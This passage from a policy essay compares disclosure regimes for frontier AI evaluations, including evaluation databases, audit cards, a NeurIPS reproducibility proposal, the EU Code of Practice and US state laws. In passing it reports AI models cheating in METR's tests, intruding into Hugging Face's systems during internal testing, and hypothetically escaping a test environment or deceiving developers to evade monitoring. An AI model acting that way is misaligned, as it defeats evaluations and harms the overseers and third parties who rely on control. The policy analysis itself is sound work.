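A blank can mean that the tester didn't report a setting, or that the tester published it somewhere the software didn't look. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, which is behind the project, goes too far in stating that a blank means "not reported" and treating it as a claim the developer chose not to make. Testers do sometimes disclose such settings, as AISI did with the token limit for its cyber ranges. The 100% missing rate for agent tests therefore probably reflects gaps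 in collection as well as in reporting.

The completeness result is even harder to interpret, because the database had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, those with a description scored 93% and those without scored 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects descriptions the project had not yet obtained, and is weak evidence of how well designers documented their benchmarks.

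These rates can also change quickly. A larger version of the corpus on the EvalEval Coalition's website has 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lack at least one setting. Only 21% of its comparisons between parties diverge. New sources that record more settings are a likelier explanation for such a large change than better habits among testers. Anyone who cites the database should give the date of the version they used, as the policymakers' guide advises.

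### One real record

Ghosh and colleagues publish a test record for Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test, GPQA Diamond, has very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Fact | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Tester | Writer, Inc., labelled "third party" |
| Testing software | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Source of the questions | A named copy of the test on Hugging Face |
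| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, where higher is better |
| Score | 0.8434 |
| Date | 18 April 2026 |
| Generation settings | Blank |

A leaderboard might show only the model's name and 84.3%. The full record also shows that an outside company ran the test, which copy of the questions it used, and that the settings are missing. A tester who got a different score would know where to start looking for the reason.

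The record can also be misleading, because the database attaches a general description of GPQA that gives the number of questions as 448. The score is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and matches 167 correct answers. The 95% interval is therefore about 79% to 89%, wider than the 81% to 87% that a reader would calculate from 448 questions.

The record lacks most of the information that matters to someone worried about biological weapons. Its single score combines biology with physics and chemistry, and nothing connects that score to a threat model. A reader also can't tell whether the model refused any questions or how long it had to reason.

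Ghosh and colleagues say their system doesn't judge whether a score is adequate for safety, because the right standard depends on the use and the jurisdiction. It therefore has no grades, rankings or pass marks. They still worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. MMLU-Pro shows how misleading that could be. Its description fills 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of the results reported on it lack basic settings.

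### Who ran the test, and on what terms

Evaluation Cards would label both Writer's test of Kimi-K2-Thinking and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol "third party", although the arrangements were very different. Writer sells its own AI models, so it is independent of Moonshot AI but not of the industry. It could download the model and test it without anyone's permission. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to test its model before release, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

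*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording these arrangements in an audit card, which can be a separate document or a section of a system card. The card has six kinds of information, and for each one the testers should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. To see how much of this testers already disclosed, the researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

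| Feature | What the card should contain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose of the test, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, safeguards in place, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
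| Review | Any independent review, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

The scores measure disclosure only. A report could earn full marks for "Review" by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

Seven of the 20 reports gave some information about access, but none described it fully. Only three scored anything for integrity, and those mostly described payments to people who took a test to provide a human baseline, rather than payments to the evaluators. No report stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

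Testers' access to the model affects how far a reassuring result can be trusted, whether the test concerns biology, cyber attacks or agents, so a common format suits information about access well.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. Some said that commercial pressure to release models can conflict with the time needed for a good test, and that guidance on timing would help. But small evaluators have little time for extra paperwork, and readers often can't verify what they write. Some testers, including SecureBio and METR, now disclose part of this information.

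### A single standard for safety claims at NeurIPS

Cards of this kind are voluntary. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, make disclosure a condition of publication. The rule would cover papers claiming, for instance, that a highly capable model is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

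They argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. Researchers who publish an image classifier usually release the code and the test images. But a company that says outside experts found its model gave no significant help with biological weapons may release only a paragraph about that finding.

The same requirements would apply whether a claim concerned biology, cyber attacks or deception. Authors would list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with what other software, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The weight a claim could carry would then depend on how much of the evidence they shared:

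- **Public:** the authors release everything needed to repeat the test, and the claim has its full weight.
- **Controlled:** a confidential panel examines the evidence and publishes a short statement on whether it is adequate. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** even the panel can't see the evidence. The claim can appear as background, but the authors can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

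Private tests fit this scheme reasonably well. For example, a company might claim that its model stays below a threshold on 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel would receive all the prompts and scoring rules, and the public would get a summary and the panel's criticisms. The prompts would stay out of later models' training data, and readers would learn much more than from a statement that an independent body had seen the prompts.

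The example also shows how limited the panel's approval is. The panel notes that the AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 results would be in doubt, which the company's calculation doesn't allow for. The company also gave the model no agent tools and didn't check whether the model had recognised the test. The panel still finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope". A minister who hears only "adequately supported" could easily think the panel had declared the model safe.

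Repeating a test also doesn't make it a good test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that reproducibility is how researchers find and correct flawed measurements, but an exact repeat of OpenAI's virology test would probably have shown the same tie between o3 and o1.

The restricted tier creates a problem when the evidence is itself an information hazard. The tier rightly stops a company from claiming that its model is safe on the basis of evidence nobody else can examine, but it also restricts researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and can't safely share the proof. Ignoring a true warning could do much more harm than ignoring a true reassurance, so the rule should treat them differently. One option would be to let such researchers publish a brief warning, labelled as unverified, while they take the evidence to a government.

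A bigger limitation is that companies don't need NeurIPS to make safety claims. They publish system cards when they release a model, whereas conference review takes months. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That is true for much of the companies' research, but they have still justified releases without it. The proposed trial of the panel would also cover at most five papers per conference cycle, and each would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of work.

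The initial stage would be much easier to copy, because it has only five checklist questions and needs no panel. A company could answer them in its next system card. Ordinary reviewers could check that the answers were present and coherent, but Vishwarupe and colleagues don't expect them to validate specialised tests without help. Biological claims would go to an institute with the right scientists, and cyber claims would go to an evaluator such as METR.

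## The EU Code of Practice: a common form plus a report on systemic risks

Any company that wants to sell its models in the EU must follow the EU's disclosure rules, whereas a conference's rules apply only to companies that submit papers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to document general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from the capabilities of such models and could spread across the EU market.

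The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. It has a chapter on copyright and two on documentation, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* and *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Chan notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that the rest should expect to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code.

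The Code combines the two designs:

| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Developers of all general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Main contents | Identity, design, licence, uses, training data, computing power, energy | Intended behaviour, risk analysis, test results, safeguards, outside evaluations |
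| When the EU's AI Office receives it | Only on request | Normally by the time the model goes on the market |
| What the public receives | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers know roughly how much computing power they used, so they can tell whether the rules apply without first running a biology test.

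However, the threshold may soon catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to consider measures of capability as well.

### Three recipients for one form

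The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has crosses beside each field to show who may receive the information. The possible recipients are the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The table shows some of the fields.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
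|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, release dates, earlier models it came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact to two figures | A range | A range |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
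| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or biased data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used in training | Exact to two figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

This resembles BSA's proposal to NIST to sort documentation by reader. It also lets a cautious developer disclose very little. The Form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words of free text, roughly a tenth of the length of the average system card that Campsie and colleagues measured.

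Even where the form has a cross, the AI Office has to ask the developer for the information, state its legal basis and purpose, and limit the request to what it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Only the companies building on the model should receive their part without asking. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer normally has 14 days to answer, though it can protect trade secrets.

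The Form would partly help the fictional hospital trace the altered copy of Heron 2.1. If Clinic-Assist's maker completed a Form, it would have to list Heron in a separate field as the model it started from, which is better than the free-text description in the G7 list. But the hash goes only to the authorities. The hospital's suppliers would have to request it or calculate it themselves, and they can't calculate it for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

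Developers do not have to publish any of the Form. The Transparency Chapter only encourages them to consider doing so, although they must publish contact details for requests. The AI Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to complete the Form if they meet the law's conditions and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. When a company becomes responsible for a model by fine-tuning someone else's, it needs to document only its own changes. Both rules spare small developers some work. Together they also mean that a fine-tuned model may have a Form that covers only the fine-tuning, with no Form for the open-source model it was built on.

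The Form has no field for the model's refusals, its safeguards or the results of capability tests. The Transparency Chapter leaves the documentation of evaluations to the Safety and Security Chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code therefore doesn't require developers to run or report any biology or cyber tests for models below the threshold.

### The four specified risks

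Developers of models with systemic risk have to analyse four specified risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful.

2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

3. Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.

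4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the person.

A developer can't skip biology just because it expects its model to be bad at the subject. For each of the four risks, it also has to define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. Meta's biology section for its Code World Model, which relied on comparisons with rival models, would probably not meet this requirement.

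To find other risks, the developer starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Possible sources include the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as colluding with other models) and its circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

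Two careful developers could end up with different lists of risks, because much is open to judgement. For example, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks as something developers must address. In the Code, these threats are only one of the five broad types of risk, so a developer could go through the process and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. It would have to describe that process to the AI Office.

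### What the AI Office receives

A Safety and Security Model Report begins with a description of the model's abilities and tendencies, how it differs from the developer's other models, which versions will be available, and how people are expected to use it. The developer must also specify how the model is intended to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt.

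The developer then has to justify releasing the model by explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, who influenced the decision and which foreseeable events would undermine its reasoning. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined described such events.

The requirements for the tests themselves are similar to STREAM's. The developer has to provide all the results that help explain the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method, the elicitation and any human baseline. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps the developer from picking only harmless examples.

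Developers answer the same questions separately for each risk in the Safety and Security Model Report, though. They have to compare scores with a human baseline "where applicable", but the Code has no equivalent of STREAM's questions about how long the experts had or what help they could use. For cyber tests, it does not specifically require developers to report whether anyone was defending the network. The closest provision is a suggestion in its glossary that developers document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. In NIST's scheme, specialist profiles could supply the missing detail. The EU relies instead on a general duty to use state-of-the-art methods, and on the AI Office to ask follow-up questions.

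The section on safeguards addresses a problem that NIST's draft leaves open by requiring developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. In the earlier example of a model with a separate classifier, a report would need to show both the model's 40% failure rate and the finished product's 5%. The developer also has to explain the limits of its safeguards and how it protects the model from theft.

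Finally, developers normally have to involve outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. Evaluators need suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate period for most tests, considerably longer than the week or so that SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. The Code doesn't specify how much money amounts to dependence, so it's unclear whether SecureBio would count as independent of the companies that help cover its costs.

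A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days. If the search fails, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

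### One biology result in both documents

Suppose the invented model from the first section, which scored 60% on a biology test, exceeds the computing threshold. Its developer could complete every field of the Form without mentioning biology. Under "Intended uses", the developer might truthfully list "writing, coding and research".

The score belongs in the Safety and Security Model Report, where the developer would have to explain how it scored the test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability and, if it had a human baseline, how people performed. It would also have to supply five randomly chosen questions with the model's answers. The AI Office could then judge whether 60% is closer to an undergraduate's level or an expert's.

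| Reader | What they would learn about the test |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The score, the method and the samples, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
| Outside evaluators | Their own results, and the developer's earlier ones where appropriate |
| National authorities | Nothing from the Form, and the developer doesn't have to send them the Safety and Security Model Report |
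| Company building on the model | Nothing automatically. It can ask, but has to need the information for its product |
| Public | At most a summary |

The company that makes the hospital's appointment agent would struggle to show that it needs a biological weapons test, but a company building a laboratory assistant would have a much stronger case.

The public summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards only at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A sentence like this invented one might be enough for biology:

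> We assessed biological risk and found it acceptable with our safeguards in place.

The developer doesn't have to publish even this summary if it isn't necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The EU has dealt with information hazards by giving nearly everything to one official reader, the AI Office. STREAM aims to let outside scientists check most of the reasoning themselves, whereas under the Code they have to trust the AI Office. The AI Office could help them by publishing a short statement for each model about which tests it had examined and whether it found the evidence adequate.

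The AI Office may not see a model's test results until the model has been on sale for three weeks. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full document up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim version. That version must include the justification for release but can omit the section with the test results.

### How detailed the intended behaviour should be

The requirement to specify intended behaviour is short, and leaves open how much detail is enough. In a policy brief published by GovAI, Chan argues that its purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit the risks. From this he derives four criteria, which are his own reading and not official guidance:

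1. The specification should include all intended behaviour that matters to systemic risk, such as limits on how far the model may act by itself.

2. Each principle should have enough detail to settle the important cases. "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons" leaves it unclear whether the model may give general facts about them.

3. It should explain how the model resolves important conflicts, for example between being honest and withholding dangerous information.

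4. It should include the system prompt for every product in which the developer itself uses the model. Grok 4 had different prompts for its chat service and for software developers.

Chan limits the third criterion to important conflicts because covering them all would be a huge task. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, and 30 principles make 435 pairs. (Chan's figure of over 800 seems to count each pair twice.)

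He also suggests how the AI Office could detect omissions. A company that advertises its model's ability to work alone evidently has intentions about autonomy, so officials could ask why the specification doesn't mention them. An early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude had no principles about autonomy.

Even a good specification describes only what the developer wants, so it would not have revealed how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. But without a specification, officials can't easily tell whether a worrying test result is a fault or a design choice. The second criterion seems the most useful for this, because a vague principle is compatible with almost any result.

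### Updates and the paperwork objection

A developer must update its Safety and Security Model Report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated version at least every six months. An industry submission in the German lobby register objects that such frequent reports produce redundant paperwork.

The objection has some merit for a model that has hardly changed, but the Code makes exceptions. Developers can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They can refer to documents they have already submitted, cover several related models in one report and reuse assessments that are still valid. Small companies can give less detail. Companies may also be able to reuse material across jurisdictions. METR's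 *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of the safety policy that the Code requires, draws on both the Code and California's law.

Regular updates are useful because a model can become more dangerous while keeping its name, as Claude Mythos Preview apparently did between two rounds of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. A larger computing budget can have a similar effect without any change to the model. A document written at launch would not reflect either change. Each update must also include a changelog explaining what changed and why, so officials don't have to reread everything.

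Six months may be too long for models that improve this quickly, so the duty to update when the facts change is more important than the fixed date. But that duty depends on the developer noticing the change and admitting that it matters, while the fixed date at least forces the developer to look again.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

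The Commission had said it would prefer informal discussions with developers and use its powers where these weren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

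One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training content and hadn't taken part in the informal discussions. The summary is the only substantial document the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish, so anyone could see that it was missing. If a developer leaves a cyber test out of its Safety and Security Model Report, hardly anyone outside the company will know. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best chance of discovering such an omission. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel for reporting its developer.

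Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in August but didn't identify the companies. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, connects the requests with the attack on Hugging Face and the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. The AI Office had reportedly found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is some evidence that legal powers add something to voluntary disclosure, although the companies' answers aren't public.

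The AI Office has limited capacity to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Thirty-six people could carefully read the documents of 15 companies, but 200 models would give each of them more than five Safety and Security Model Reports to read, before any updates. The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts. It is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the news site Heise.

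Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before release. The duties to test a model and report serious incidents apply once it is on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

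The Code goes further than this reading of the law. Its signatories commit to managing risks during development and to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. They should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. For Anthropic's incidents, the five days would have started only when the company found them in its July review. But the Code is voluntary, and a Safety and Security Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use may never have to write one.

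The rules on updates partly close this gap. A serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" can require a developer to revise its Safety and Security Model Report for a model already on sale. If an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and the developer sells a similar model, the AI Office should therefore receive a new assessment of the model on sale. The developer initially decides whether the two are similar enough.

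## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a report on their own websites, but give them much more freedom over what to put in it than the EU's Code does. Under the Code, most of the detail goes to one office, and the public may get only a summary.

California was the first of the three states to legislate. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. Their report led to SB 53, a much narrower bill that the California State Assembly described in an analysis as "very light-touch". It became law in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026.

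### What California requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 basic calculations. This is ten times the EU's threshold, and it includes the computing power used to fine-tune an existing model. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must contain:

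1. the developer's website address
2. a way for people to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the types of output it produces, such as text or images
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these concerns safety tests. A "large" frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company could train an equally dangerous model and publish only the seven basic items. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass another law.

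A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
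- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute.

The cyber category covers attacks that a model carries out by itself, but apparently not help given to a criminal in planning an attack and writing the code. Most large developers' own cyber thresholds include such help, at least when it is given to people with little expertise. The list also leaves out the manipulation of large populations, one of the EU's four specified risks.

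### The same template in three states

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model. The common model is the closer description for the transparency report, because the laws list the required items in almost the same words.

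The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing and revenue thresholds | 10^26 calculations, $500 million | Same | Same |
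| Definition of catastrophic risk | As above | Same | Same |
| Basic report | Seven items | Same | Same |
| Extra items for large developers | Four summaries | Same | Same, in a machine-readable format |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Describes the developer's approach to ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten | As in California |
| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in New York |
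| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Redaction | Allowed on listed grounds, with an explanation | Same | Same |

California and New York have identical requirements for reports, but New York's duty to describe the framework is probably a little stronger because it includes the words "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements identical for both frameworks and reports. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts. The state office that receives the statement can decide its format and ask for other information, so it might be able to add questions about safety.

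The Illinois Act calls for the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it doesn't list any fields for the file. A developer could put a page of prose into one text field. Finding a biology score with software would then be as hard as it is with free text in the G7 parts list.

### Naming the risks but not the questions

California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". What it standardised was the headings. The developer still chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. The Act doesn't define a "summary" either. The invented developer from the first section, if it were large enough, might write:

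> We assessed weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control under our safety framework. All three risks were below our thresholds. An outside company tested the model's knowledge of biology.

This report covers every risk that the law names, gives a result for each and mentions an outside evaluator, but it includes no scores. Another developer could publish all of its scores with baselines and elicitation methods, and both reports might well comply.

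The safety framework can make the summary more informative, because a large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. If the developer commits to running more biology tests on any model that scores 60% or above, readers can look for those tests in the report, and the state can act if the developer never ran them. A commitment only to "consider a range of evidence" leaves the state almost nothing to enforce. The laws therefore give cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

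Frameworks can also bring in specialist standards without a change in the law. They must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Although none of the three laws requires it, a company could commit in its framework to using STREAM for its biology tests and a similar standard for its cyber tests, and the general duty to comply would then make those commitments binding.

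The fines are small for large developers. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

### Checking one system card

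A developer can meet these duties in a system card instead of a separate report. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is a useful test of how much a reader can verify. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes several parts of the card.

The release date and the main restriction on the model's use are easy to check. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April. It gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and doesn't plan to sell it generally, on the grounds that it can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Under SB 53, even a limited release counts as deployment unless the recipients mainly develop or evaluate the model. Confirming the languages and output types would take a few minutes, but only the partners have the access to do it.

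The risk assessments are harder to verify. In one virology trial, one group used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards, another used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third worked without AI. Readers can see that this design is sensible, since it compares the new model with both the older one and no AI, and they can check it against what Anthropic's framework promised. They can't repeat the trial, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders the version without safeguards.

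The role of outside evaluators is easiest to check when they publish something themselves, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5. If an evaluator has agreed to stay silent, readers have only the developer's summary.

Readers may also be unable to tell whether the law applies to a model. That depends on whether the developer's computing power exceeded a threshold, but the transparency report doesn't have to state how much was used. The AI Office can at least request this figure through the EU's form.

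### What developers can redact

All three laws let developers redact published documents where this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose, and keep the original for five years. A notice in a biology section could read:

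> Removed: two test questions and the prompts we used to bypass the safeguards. Reason: public safety.

This shows readers that the questions and prompts exist, which a blank would not. Most voluntary model cards provide less information.

The rule has a large gap, though, because it applies to information that a developer removes from a document, and the laws require only summaries of the risk assessments. If the invented developer never puts its 60% biology score in the summary, it has arguably redacted nothing and owes no explanation. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that published its most reassuring score and hid a worse one. But the prohibition doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and someone would have to find out about the worse score before the prohibition could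 be enforced.

The laws also set no middle tier between publishing a report's details and withholding them. The Frontier Model Forum proposes sharing the sensitive details of biology tests with government agencies and selected researchers. California's redaction rule lets developers keep the full text to themselves, so no independent biologist has to judge whether a deletion was necessary.

### The Illinois audit

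The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

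The state also receives the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who can compare the deletions with the reasons given for them. The Act would be stronger if it required auditors to state whether they agree with those reasons. This would add very little work for an auditor who had already read the full documents, and it would serve much the same purpose as STREAM's third-party attestation.

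The audit has to establish whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but it doesn't have to assess the model's safety or the quality of the tests. If a framework includes no human baselines, an auditor could find that a report fully complies even though readers can't interpret any of its scores.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose more demanding audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would check a company's claims and also judge its practices against the best in the industry, using staff interviews, training records and access to the model's internal workings. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, which is too fast for an annual audit, and would have it lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. They also grade audits by how much confidence they provide, and conclude that the two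 highest grades aren't yet feasible. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, so a clean audit in Illinois will still depend partly on the developer's honesty.

### One report on internal use

A developer must produce a transparency report only when it gives someone outside the company access to the model. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. During such a period, a company's staff may be using its most capable model, sometimes without safeguards, to work on the systems that train and test the next one. The three states address this by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, which go to officials in confidence and are exempt from public-records laws. Because the summaries are due every three months, six weeks of internal use could begin and end between two of them.

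The duty to report incidents doesn't reliably fill the gap. Most of the events that count as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could have argued either way about whether it was a critical safety incident when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing.

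Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to give developers one format for internal-use reports, meant to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. They acknowledge that the EU's rules apply less clearly to internal use, and that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects. Illinois passed its law after the guide appeared, but its clause on internal use is similar enough that the format should work there too.

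The guide considers two threats, an AI model that does harm on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer gives evidence on means, motive and opportunity:

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
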